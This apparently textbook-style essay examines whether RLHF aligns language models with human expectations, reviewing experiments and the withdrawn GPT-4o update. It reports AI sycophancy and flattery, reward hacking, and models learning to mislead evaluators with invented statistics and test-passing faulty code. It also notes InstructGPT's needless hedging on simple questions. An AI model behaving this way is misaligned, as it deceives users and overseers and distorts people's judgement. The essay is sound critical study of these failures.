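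Pass@k depends on variety as well as ability. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, while a trained model always solves 90% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model would solve 90% and the base model 5%. With 128 attempts, the trained model would still solve 90%, but the base model would solve about 99.9%. The base model may also guess some short numerical answers correctly.

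The difference between selecting responses the base model could already write and adding new ones is partly a matter of degree, because a softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. In the Countdown experiments by Samineni and colleagues, training raised a Qwen model's success rate from 0.1% to 71%. If the original rate was the same for every problem, the untrained model would have needed about 700 attempts for an even chance of solving one. In theory this may count as selection, but for a user it is a new ability. The rare tokens that Meng and colleagues found matter for the same reason, since a solution that depends on several of them is possible but very unlikely. If it needs five tokens that each have a base probability of 0.01, the base model will write all five about once in ten billion attempts.

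Training could still reach that solution in stages, if the first of these choices earns reward on easier problems and becomes common before harder problems require the next. Without such intermediate rewards, there may be nothing to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that roughly this kind of curriculum can take a model beyond its base model's abilities.

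The question is harder to test with a reward model, because open-ended requests have no fixed set of solved problems to count. In the closest comparison, Kirk and colleagues tested RLHF against selection alone, using the reward model to pick the best of 16 responses from the supervised model without changing any weights. Selection did better on summaries, so RLHF had produced nothing there that selection could not match. RLHF did better on instructions, but this fits both explanations, because RLHF can also favour good responses that the supervised model already writes, but less than once in 16 attempts.

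## Why the feedback should align outputs with human expectations, and where the argument fails

The case for training a language model on human feedback has five premises.

1. Pretraining makes a model write likely text, which is often not the text that a user wants.
2. People can judge a finished response more easily than they can write an ideal one or state the rules for writing it.
3. A reward model trained on their judgements extends them to responses that nobody has read.
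4. Reinforcement learning raises the scores of the responses that the policy itself writes.
5. The judgements track what people expect and want.

If all five are true, the policy's outputs move towards human expectations. The first four alone support only the weaker conclusion that outputs move towards whatever raters approve of.

### Approval, expectation and interest

If a student asks, "91 is prime, isn't it?", a hurried rater may approve of a response that agrees and adds a fluent reason. The student's considered expectation (what they would want if they knew the facts and had time to think) is presumably a correction. A hint to try dividing by 7 may serve their interest (what is good for them) better, even if they would rather have the answer.

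RLHF collects only raters' approval. Raters who miss errors or enjoy flattery may approve of responses that they wouldn't want on reflection. Even a response that people would want on reflection can be against their interests, because people sometimes knowingly want things that are bad for them. The rater is also often a different person from the user and has to guess what the user meant. Most of the evidence for the argument consists of win rates, which also measure approval.

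### The early experiments

Ziegler and colleagues began in 2019 by testing whether feedback works. For each excerpt from a book, people chose the happiest or most vivid of four continuations. After training on 5,000 of these choices, the model produced continuations that a majority of three raters preferred to the original model's in 86% to 88% of cases, and 20,000 choices gave no better results. The team also trained a model using a classifier that recognised positive product reviews as the reward. Raters preferred the model trained on human choices 77% of the time, which suggests that the choices contained information the classifier lacked.

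Stiennon and colleagues set a harder task in 2020, summarising a Reddit post in fewer than 48 tokens. They measured how often people preferred a model's summary to the one the post's author had written. People preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-weight model trained on feedback 61% of the time, and those from a supervised model ten times larger 43% of the time. Part of the gain came from length, because the feedback models wrote longer summaries. After a correction for length, people still preferred the 6.7-billion-weight feedback model's summaries to those by the posts' authors about 65% of the time.

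In 2022, contractors preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time, though both models have 175 billion weights. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to the full-sized GPT-3. Training the large model with reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3, so Ouyang and colleagues concluded that they could help their customers with less computing by training on feedback than by building a larger model.

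| Model trained on feedback | Compared with | Preferred | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, happy continuations | Original GPT-2 | 88% | Ziegler and colleagues |
| GPT-2, Reddit summaries | Supervised GPT-2 | 97% | Ziegler and colleagues |
| GPT-2, Reddit summaries | First three sentences of the post | 45% | Ziegler and colleagues |
| 1.3 billion weights, Reddit summaries | Authors' own summaries | 61% | Stiennon and colleagues |
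| InstructGPT, 175 billion weights | GPT-3 | 85% | Ouyang and colleagues |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion weights | GPT-3 with sample answers in the prompt | 71% | Ouyang and colleagues |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion weights | Supervised GPT-3 | 73% | Ouyang and colleagues |

Some of the InstructGPT results concern specific behaviours rather than general approval. On tasks such as summarising, where a response should use only the information supplied, InstructGPT models invented facts in 21% of responses, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, they gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. They were about 25% less likely than GPT-3 to write toxic text when the prompt asked for respect, but more likely to do so when it asked for toxicity. The toxicity results are consistent with the models having learned to follow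 instructions, including harmful ones.

The comparisons with supervised models matter most here because they show what reinforcement learning adds to imitation, but they are not quite fair. InstructGPT learned from rankings that the supervised model never used. Stiennon and colleagues spent thousands of hours of raters' time on comparisons and could not afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations. So neither experiment shows that judging responses is a better use of people's time than writing them.

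In later studies, whether RLHF did better than imitation alone depended on the measure. RLHF did better in experiments by Kirk and colleagues, where GPT-4 judged quality. Studies from 2024 and 2026 that measured correctness or flattery instead of preference found that reinforcement learning either helped little or made results worse.

### Likely text and judging

Stiennon and colleagues found direct evidence for the first premise. They took pairs of summaries written by their feedback models and checked which one people preferred. The supervised model gave the preferred summary the higher probability at most half the time, while the reward model gave it the higher score 62% of the time. Once responses are fairly good, a response's likelihood apparently has little to do with whether people prefer it.

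But this premise is only a reason not to use a pretrained model as it is. Supervised fine-tuning and good prompts are also ways to get the text people want. When GPT-3's prompt included sample answers, InstructGPT's win rate over it fell from 85% to 71%. The case for reinforcement learning in particular therefore depends on the second premise, that people are better at judging responses than at writing them.

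If people prefer a model's summary of a Reddit post to the one its author wrote, they can evidently recognise something better than a person wrote. This supports the argument only to a degree, because the Reddit users were adding a quick line to their posts, and a paid writer might have done better.

Judging outputs is also difficult. When two members of Ziegler and colleagues' team each chose the best of four summaries, they agreed 61% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. One summary may be accurate but leave out the main point, while another covers everything in bad grammar, and two careful people can disagree about which fault is worse. The team suggested asking raters to describe or correct problems instead, since people who disagree about which fault is worse may still agree that both are faults.

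### New responses

The third premise holds fairly well for responses like those in the training data. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small improvements to summaries. Their larger reward model scored the improved version higher 83% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84% of the time. When the team swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that the wrong person did something, the reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. Its rankings of news summaries also matched people's preferences nearly as often as people agreed with one another, although it was trained only on Reddit data.

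The reward model was biased towards longer summaries, though. When an improvement made a summary shorter, the reward model preferred the improved version only 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people. Training pushes the language model towards outputs that score well because of such biases. Under strong optimisation, an earlier version of this reward model ranked summaries in roughly the opposite order to people.

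The usual remedy is to collect new comparisons of the policy's latest responses. In roughly two thirds of cases in Ziegler and colleagues' summarising experiments, people preferred a policy trained this way to one trained using only comparisons of the original model's responses. The new comparisons made no difference on the simpler style tasks. They correct the reward model only where raters notice the fault, so the remedy also depends on the fifth premise.

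### Optimisation in the wrong direction

An accident in Ziegler and colleagues' project is strong evidence for the fourth premise. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the continuations that people would rate lowest. Reversing the reward alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the same error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy stayed close to natural language. The instructions had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The team was asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

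Reversing the scores changes the factor $e^{R/\beta}$ in the formula for the best policy under the penalty to $e^{-R/\beta}$. In the earlier example with four answers about 91 and β = 1, this raises the probability of a bare "Yes", the worst answer, from 0.30 to 0.57 and lowers that of "No" with a reason from 0.10 to 0.01, but all the responses remain fluent.

The accident also suggests that the reward model had learned the instructions well, since it gave its lowest scores to the text they singled out. Only the sign was wrong, and that kind of error is easy to spot once somebody reads the output. The team proposed letting any rater stop the training, much as any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord to halt production. A reward that is wrong on only a few prompts is harder to notice.

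### Raters check what is easy to check

Ziegler and colleagues' summaries are the classic case against the fifth premise. Their policy copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. The copying was selective, since summaries began with the post's first three words in 28% of all cases, but in only 0.2% of cases where the post opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hey".

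The copying model's summaries were more accurate than those of the supervised model, which paraphrased. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each model for each dataset, the copying model's were accurate for 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles, compared with 8 and 19 for the supervised model, which often mixed up names. Raters were told to penalise inaccuracy but were not told to penalise copying, so in this respect the policy's behaviour was consistent with the instructions.

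That does not explain why raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. They also preferred the first three sentences of the text to the human summaries, by similar margins. The researchers suspected that some raters mainly checked whether a summary was copied, because this is a quick way to confirm its accuracy. When choosing among four Reddit summaries, a researcher and a rater agreed only 38% of the time, far less often than two researchers did.

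The obvious remedy is to inform raters better, which Stiennon and colleagues tried a year later. They gave raters detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them individual feedback on their work. They also collected comparisons in large batches, which left time to check quality. Raters then agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, slightly more than researchers agreed with each other. The earlier figure was 38%, but those raters chose among four summaries instead of two, so the rise exaggerates the improvement. Still, the new policies no longer relied on copying.

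Instructing raters makes them agree with the people who instruct them, which helps only as far as those people are right. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT gave long, hedging answers to simple questions partly because they had instructed raters to reward humility. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately.

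### Flattery

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users or praise them even when they are wrong. InstructGPT already showed a mild form of this when it offered several theories about why it is important to eat socks after meditating. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this to a lack of training prompts with false premises.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes it worse. They consider a prompt that contains a false belief and divide the possible responses into those that agree with it and those that correct it. At the optimum under the KL penalty, agreement becomes more common than in the reference model exactly when

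$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{agree}}\big[e^{R/\beta}\big] > \mathbb{E}_{\text{correct}}\big[e^{R/\beta}\big]$$

where each average is over the reference model's responses of that kind. Suppose the reference model agrees 30% of the time that 91 is prime. If agreeing responses score 2 and corrections score 1, training with β = 1 raises agreement to 54%.

Comparing average scores is enough when the penalty is strong, but rare high scores can decide the outcome when it is weaker. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing responses score 0 and the tenth, an especially charming one, scores 5, so that agreeing responses average 0.5. With β = 10, agreement falls slightly, from 30% to 29%. With β = 1, it rises to 71%, because the policy concentrates on the charming response.

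Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in scores to the raters. If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, agreeing responses get a higher average score than correcting ones exactly when the log-odds that people prefer the agreeing response are positive on average. The reward model can learn to reward agreement even if raters favour neither side of any debate, as long as they prefer responses that agree with the user whatever the user believes.

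To see how common this is, the team took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and had a model write 64 responses agreeing with the user and 64 correcting them for each question. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses led to more agreement on those prompts as the number of responses grew, and less on the others. A model trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than its supervised version.

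So on most of these prompts the truthful response gets the higher reward, and feedback should help. This is consistent with the PPO model still being more sycophantic overall. The supervised model may rarely have agreed with the user on the prompts where correction gets the higher reward, which would leave little to improve there. The test responses were also written on instruction, so they may differ from what a policy would write without it.

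### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case in a deployed product is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the rollout was complete. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

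Before release, the new model scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so it gave more weight to the users' reaction and released the model. The company later said this was the wrong decision. The users' approval was genuine, but it was a poor guide to what they would have wanted on reflection.

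One common reply to the argument's critics is that combining several reward models keeps any single bias from deciding the outcome. OpenAI had already done this in the case above, with separate signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like an answer, but someone still has to choose the weights. Suppose a correction scores 2 for quality and 0 for user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 1 and 3. If quality counts for 80% and feedback for 20%, the correction scores higher, 1.6 to 1.4. If the weights are 70% and 30%, the flattering answer scores higher by the same margin.

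The other reply is to write down principles. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy at the time. That guidance had no effect on this release because neither the rewards nor the tests enforced it strongly enough. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy and to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that rewards become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the response, because people who share a misconception will prefer to see it confirmed. Thumbs-up data are collected this way. Independent raters would avoid this problem, but Ouyang and colleagues point out that their contractors had to infer what a user wanted from the prompt alone and could get it wrong.

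### Approval against interest

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how flattery affects the people who receive it. The study tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini versions that have since been superseded. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

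The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one of them, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a more critical model. After eight turns, those who had talked to the sycophantic model felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when participants only imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. Yet people rated the sycophantic responses higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again.

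A reward model trained on these participants' ratings would therefore favour the responses that distorted their judgement, whether or not they were right about their conflicts. If the participants knew the full effects of a response, they probably would not all choose one that left them more certain of themselves and less willing to make up. The experiments measured intentions right after the conversation and did not track what people did later.

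### Whether reinforcement learning is to blame

Sycophancy also has sources other than preference training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions to follow five families of open models with 7 to 8 billion weights from pretraining to release, and separated two behaviours that other studies often mix.

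Models can defer to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model already did this, and deferred more to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. That makes sense for a model of human text, where agreement tends to follow a professor's claims. Later training changed how much the models deferred, but mostly kept the same ranking of sources.

The other is giving up a correct answer when the user objects, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answer. Released models dropped it more than half the time when they had initially favored it by a small margin, and in 6% to 52% of cases even when the margin was large. If the user named a different answer, the trained models switched to it 61% to 100% of the time.

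This second behaviour does come from later training, but it appeared with supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. In the Tülu 3 family, the supervised model gave in most often, and DPO reduced the problem. In OLMo 2, the problem grew at every stage. The preference stage here was DPO, so the comparison with RLHF is indirect. The results still suggest that the data matter more than the algorithm. Demonstrations in which the assistant apologises whenever a user complains could also teach a model to give in.

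Yao and colleagues also show why the usual measure, how often a model changes its answer, can mislead. A model changes its answer only if the user's claim shifts the probabilities by more than the original answer's lead. Post-training made that lead 2 to 20 times larger, so the trained models changed their answers less often in a single turn. Yet in most model families, the claim moved their logits at least as much as in the pretrained models. The larger lead also makes wrong answers harder to correct.

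Where preference training is the cause, Shapira and colleagues propose a specific remedy. It subtracts a penalty from the score of every response that agrees with a false belief:

$$\lambda = \beta \log \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{agree}}[e^{R/\beta}]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{correct}}[e^{R/\beta}]}$$

or nothing if this is negative. In the first example above, where agreement scored 2 and correction 1, the penalty is 1 and agreement returns to 30%. They prove that among all policies no more sycophantic than the reference model, the resulting one is closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. But the remedy needs a program that recognises agreement and knows which beliefs are false, and the policy may learn to exploit that program's mistakes. It also leaves untouched any sycophancy that the reference model already has, which on Yao and colleagues' evidence may be a good deal.

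### More convincing without being more correct

A policy can earn approval by flattering people. It can also do so by making its errors harder to find, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They chose tasks with known correct answers so that they could compare people's approval with whether the answers were correct.

In the reading task, a model with 7 billion parameters answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests. They earned more for correct decisions.

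The team ran PPO with three different rewards. Two were reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's general preferences between chatbots and the other on evaluations of answers and arguments like those in the task. The third, for programming, was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. This imitated the evaluators, who had written two or three simple tests per program in a pilot study.

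| Task and reward | Rise in approval, points | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases. Although nobody had designed the rewards to encourage it, the trained models supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments, and wrote faulty programs that passed all the tests evaluators thought of writing. These programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic.

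When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong. So the algorithm worked, and the fault was in the reward. That is a good reason to use a reliable verifier where one exists, but for many requests nobody can write one.

One objection to the experiment is that its evaluators were short of time. People without a time limit supplied the correct answers for the reading task, so patient readers can evidently do better. But the task-specific reward model was also trained on judgements from people without a time limit, and using it led to the same rise in convincing errors. Careful judgements in training were apparently not enough to prevent this, perhaps because the reward model learned them imperfectly.

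Asking more raters would help only with errors that raters make independently. If three raters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78% of the time. If a persuasive argument misleads all three in the same way, the majority does no better than one of them. Most of Wen and colleagues' evaluators (71% to 90%, depending on the setting) made more mistakes after the model's training, so the problem was not limited to a few careless people.

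AI-assisted evaluation is the more ambitious reply. A second model can point out flaws, write harder tests, break a task into smaller parts or argue the opposite side. An assistant that suggested less obvious tests would directly address the weakness in the programming task. However, Wen and colleagues note that most studies of such assistance had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. They also tested a detector based on a network's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did hardly better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own models.

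### Whose expectations count

Even if people judged responses perfectly, developers would still have to choose whose judgement to use. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of particular people. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and settled unclear cases. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, admitted from a waiting list that began with its employees' contacts. A customer may also want something that its users do not, such as a chatbot that keeps them online as long as possible.

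A separate group of contractors who had produced no training data also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, at about the same rate, so the model had learned more than the habits of the first group. But the new contractors came from the same two companies as the first, so their preferences are weak evidence about people with very different expectations.

To save money, most of the comparisons were judged by only one contractor each. That makes it impossible to tell mistakes, which should be removed, from real differences of opinion, which should be kept. Averaging removes random mistakes, but it also removes minority opinions, which may be the ones that matter most. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to members of a minority when a text particularly affects that group.

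Combining opinions into one score can also produce results that most people reject. Suppose users ask for career advice, and a response can give a recommendation, list pros and cons, or only ask questions. Sixty percent of raters rank the recommendation first, the list second and the questions last. The other 40% rank the list first, the questions second and the recommendation last. If raters compare every pair equally often, the win rates are as follows.

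| Response | Against recommendation | Against list | Against questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| List of pros and cons | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Questions | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to this data ranks responses by their average win rate, so the list gets the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer the recommendation to it. Without the questions in the comparisons, the recommendation would have come first, so the ranking depends on which alternatives the developers happened to show. One can defend the list as a compromise that nobody dislikes, but it wins under a voting rule that came with the training procedure and was never discussed.

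With a weak KL penalty, even a slightly lower score may make the policy stop offering the recommendation altogether. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the withdrawn update, concedes that with 500 million weekly users, "a single default can't capture every preference".

One reply is to train separate models or reward models for different groups, or a single model that adapts to a description of the user's values. Ouyang and colleagues see this as a path forward, but warn that a model that suits one group may still affect everybody else. It would also do nothing to reduce flattery, since a model trained to adapt to each user's preferences is rewarded even more for telling users what they like to hear.

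### Whether preferences are the right target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes the more basic objection that preferences are the wrong target, even if developers measure and combine them well. People's preferences depend on their values and reasons and change with the situation, but a choice between two responses records none of this. A rater may reject a response because it is false, rude or too long, and the comparison looks the same in each case.

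Some critics doubt that a single number can represent what people value. Suppose a rater can't say whether a blunt but clear response is better or worse than a kind but vague one. If the two were equally good, correcting one typing error in the blunt response would make it the better one, but the rater will probably still be unable to decide. Scores can't represent this, because both versions of the blunt response would need the same score as the kind one, yet the corrected version should score higher than the original. A reward model still assigns a score to each response, and training acts on the differences.

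Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences with standards that suit an AI system's role and that the people it affects could agree on. A good doctor or teacher follows norms that most people accept, even if they disagree about much else, rather than simply doing what patients or pupils prefer. The standard for a tutor would require correcting the student who asked about 91, regardless of what the student or a rater liked.

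On this view, comparisons can still be useful as evidence of whether a response meets the standard. Raters already follow written instructions, and rubrics make the criteria explicit. The objection is therefore a stronger argument against treating approval as the goal than against collecting judgements. Somebody still has to write the standards and decide who must agree to them, which is a hard political problem. People will also disagree about how general terms such as "respectful" apply to a given response, so some disagreement will remain when raters or models apply the rubric.
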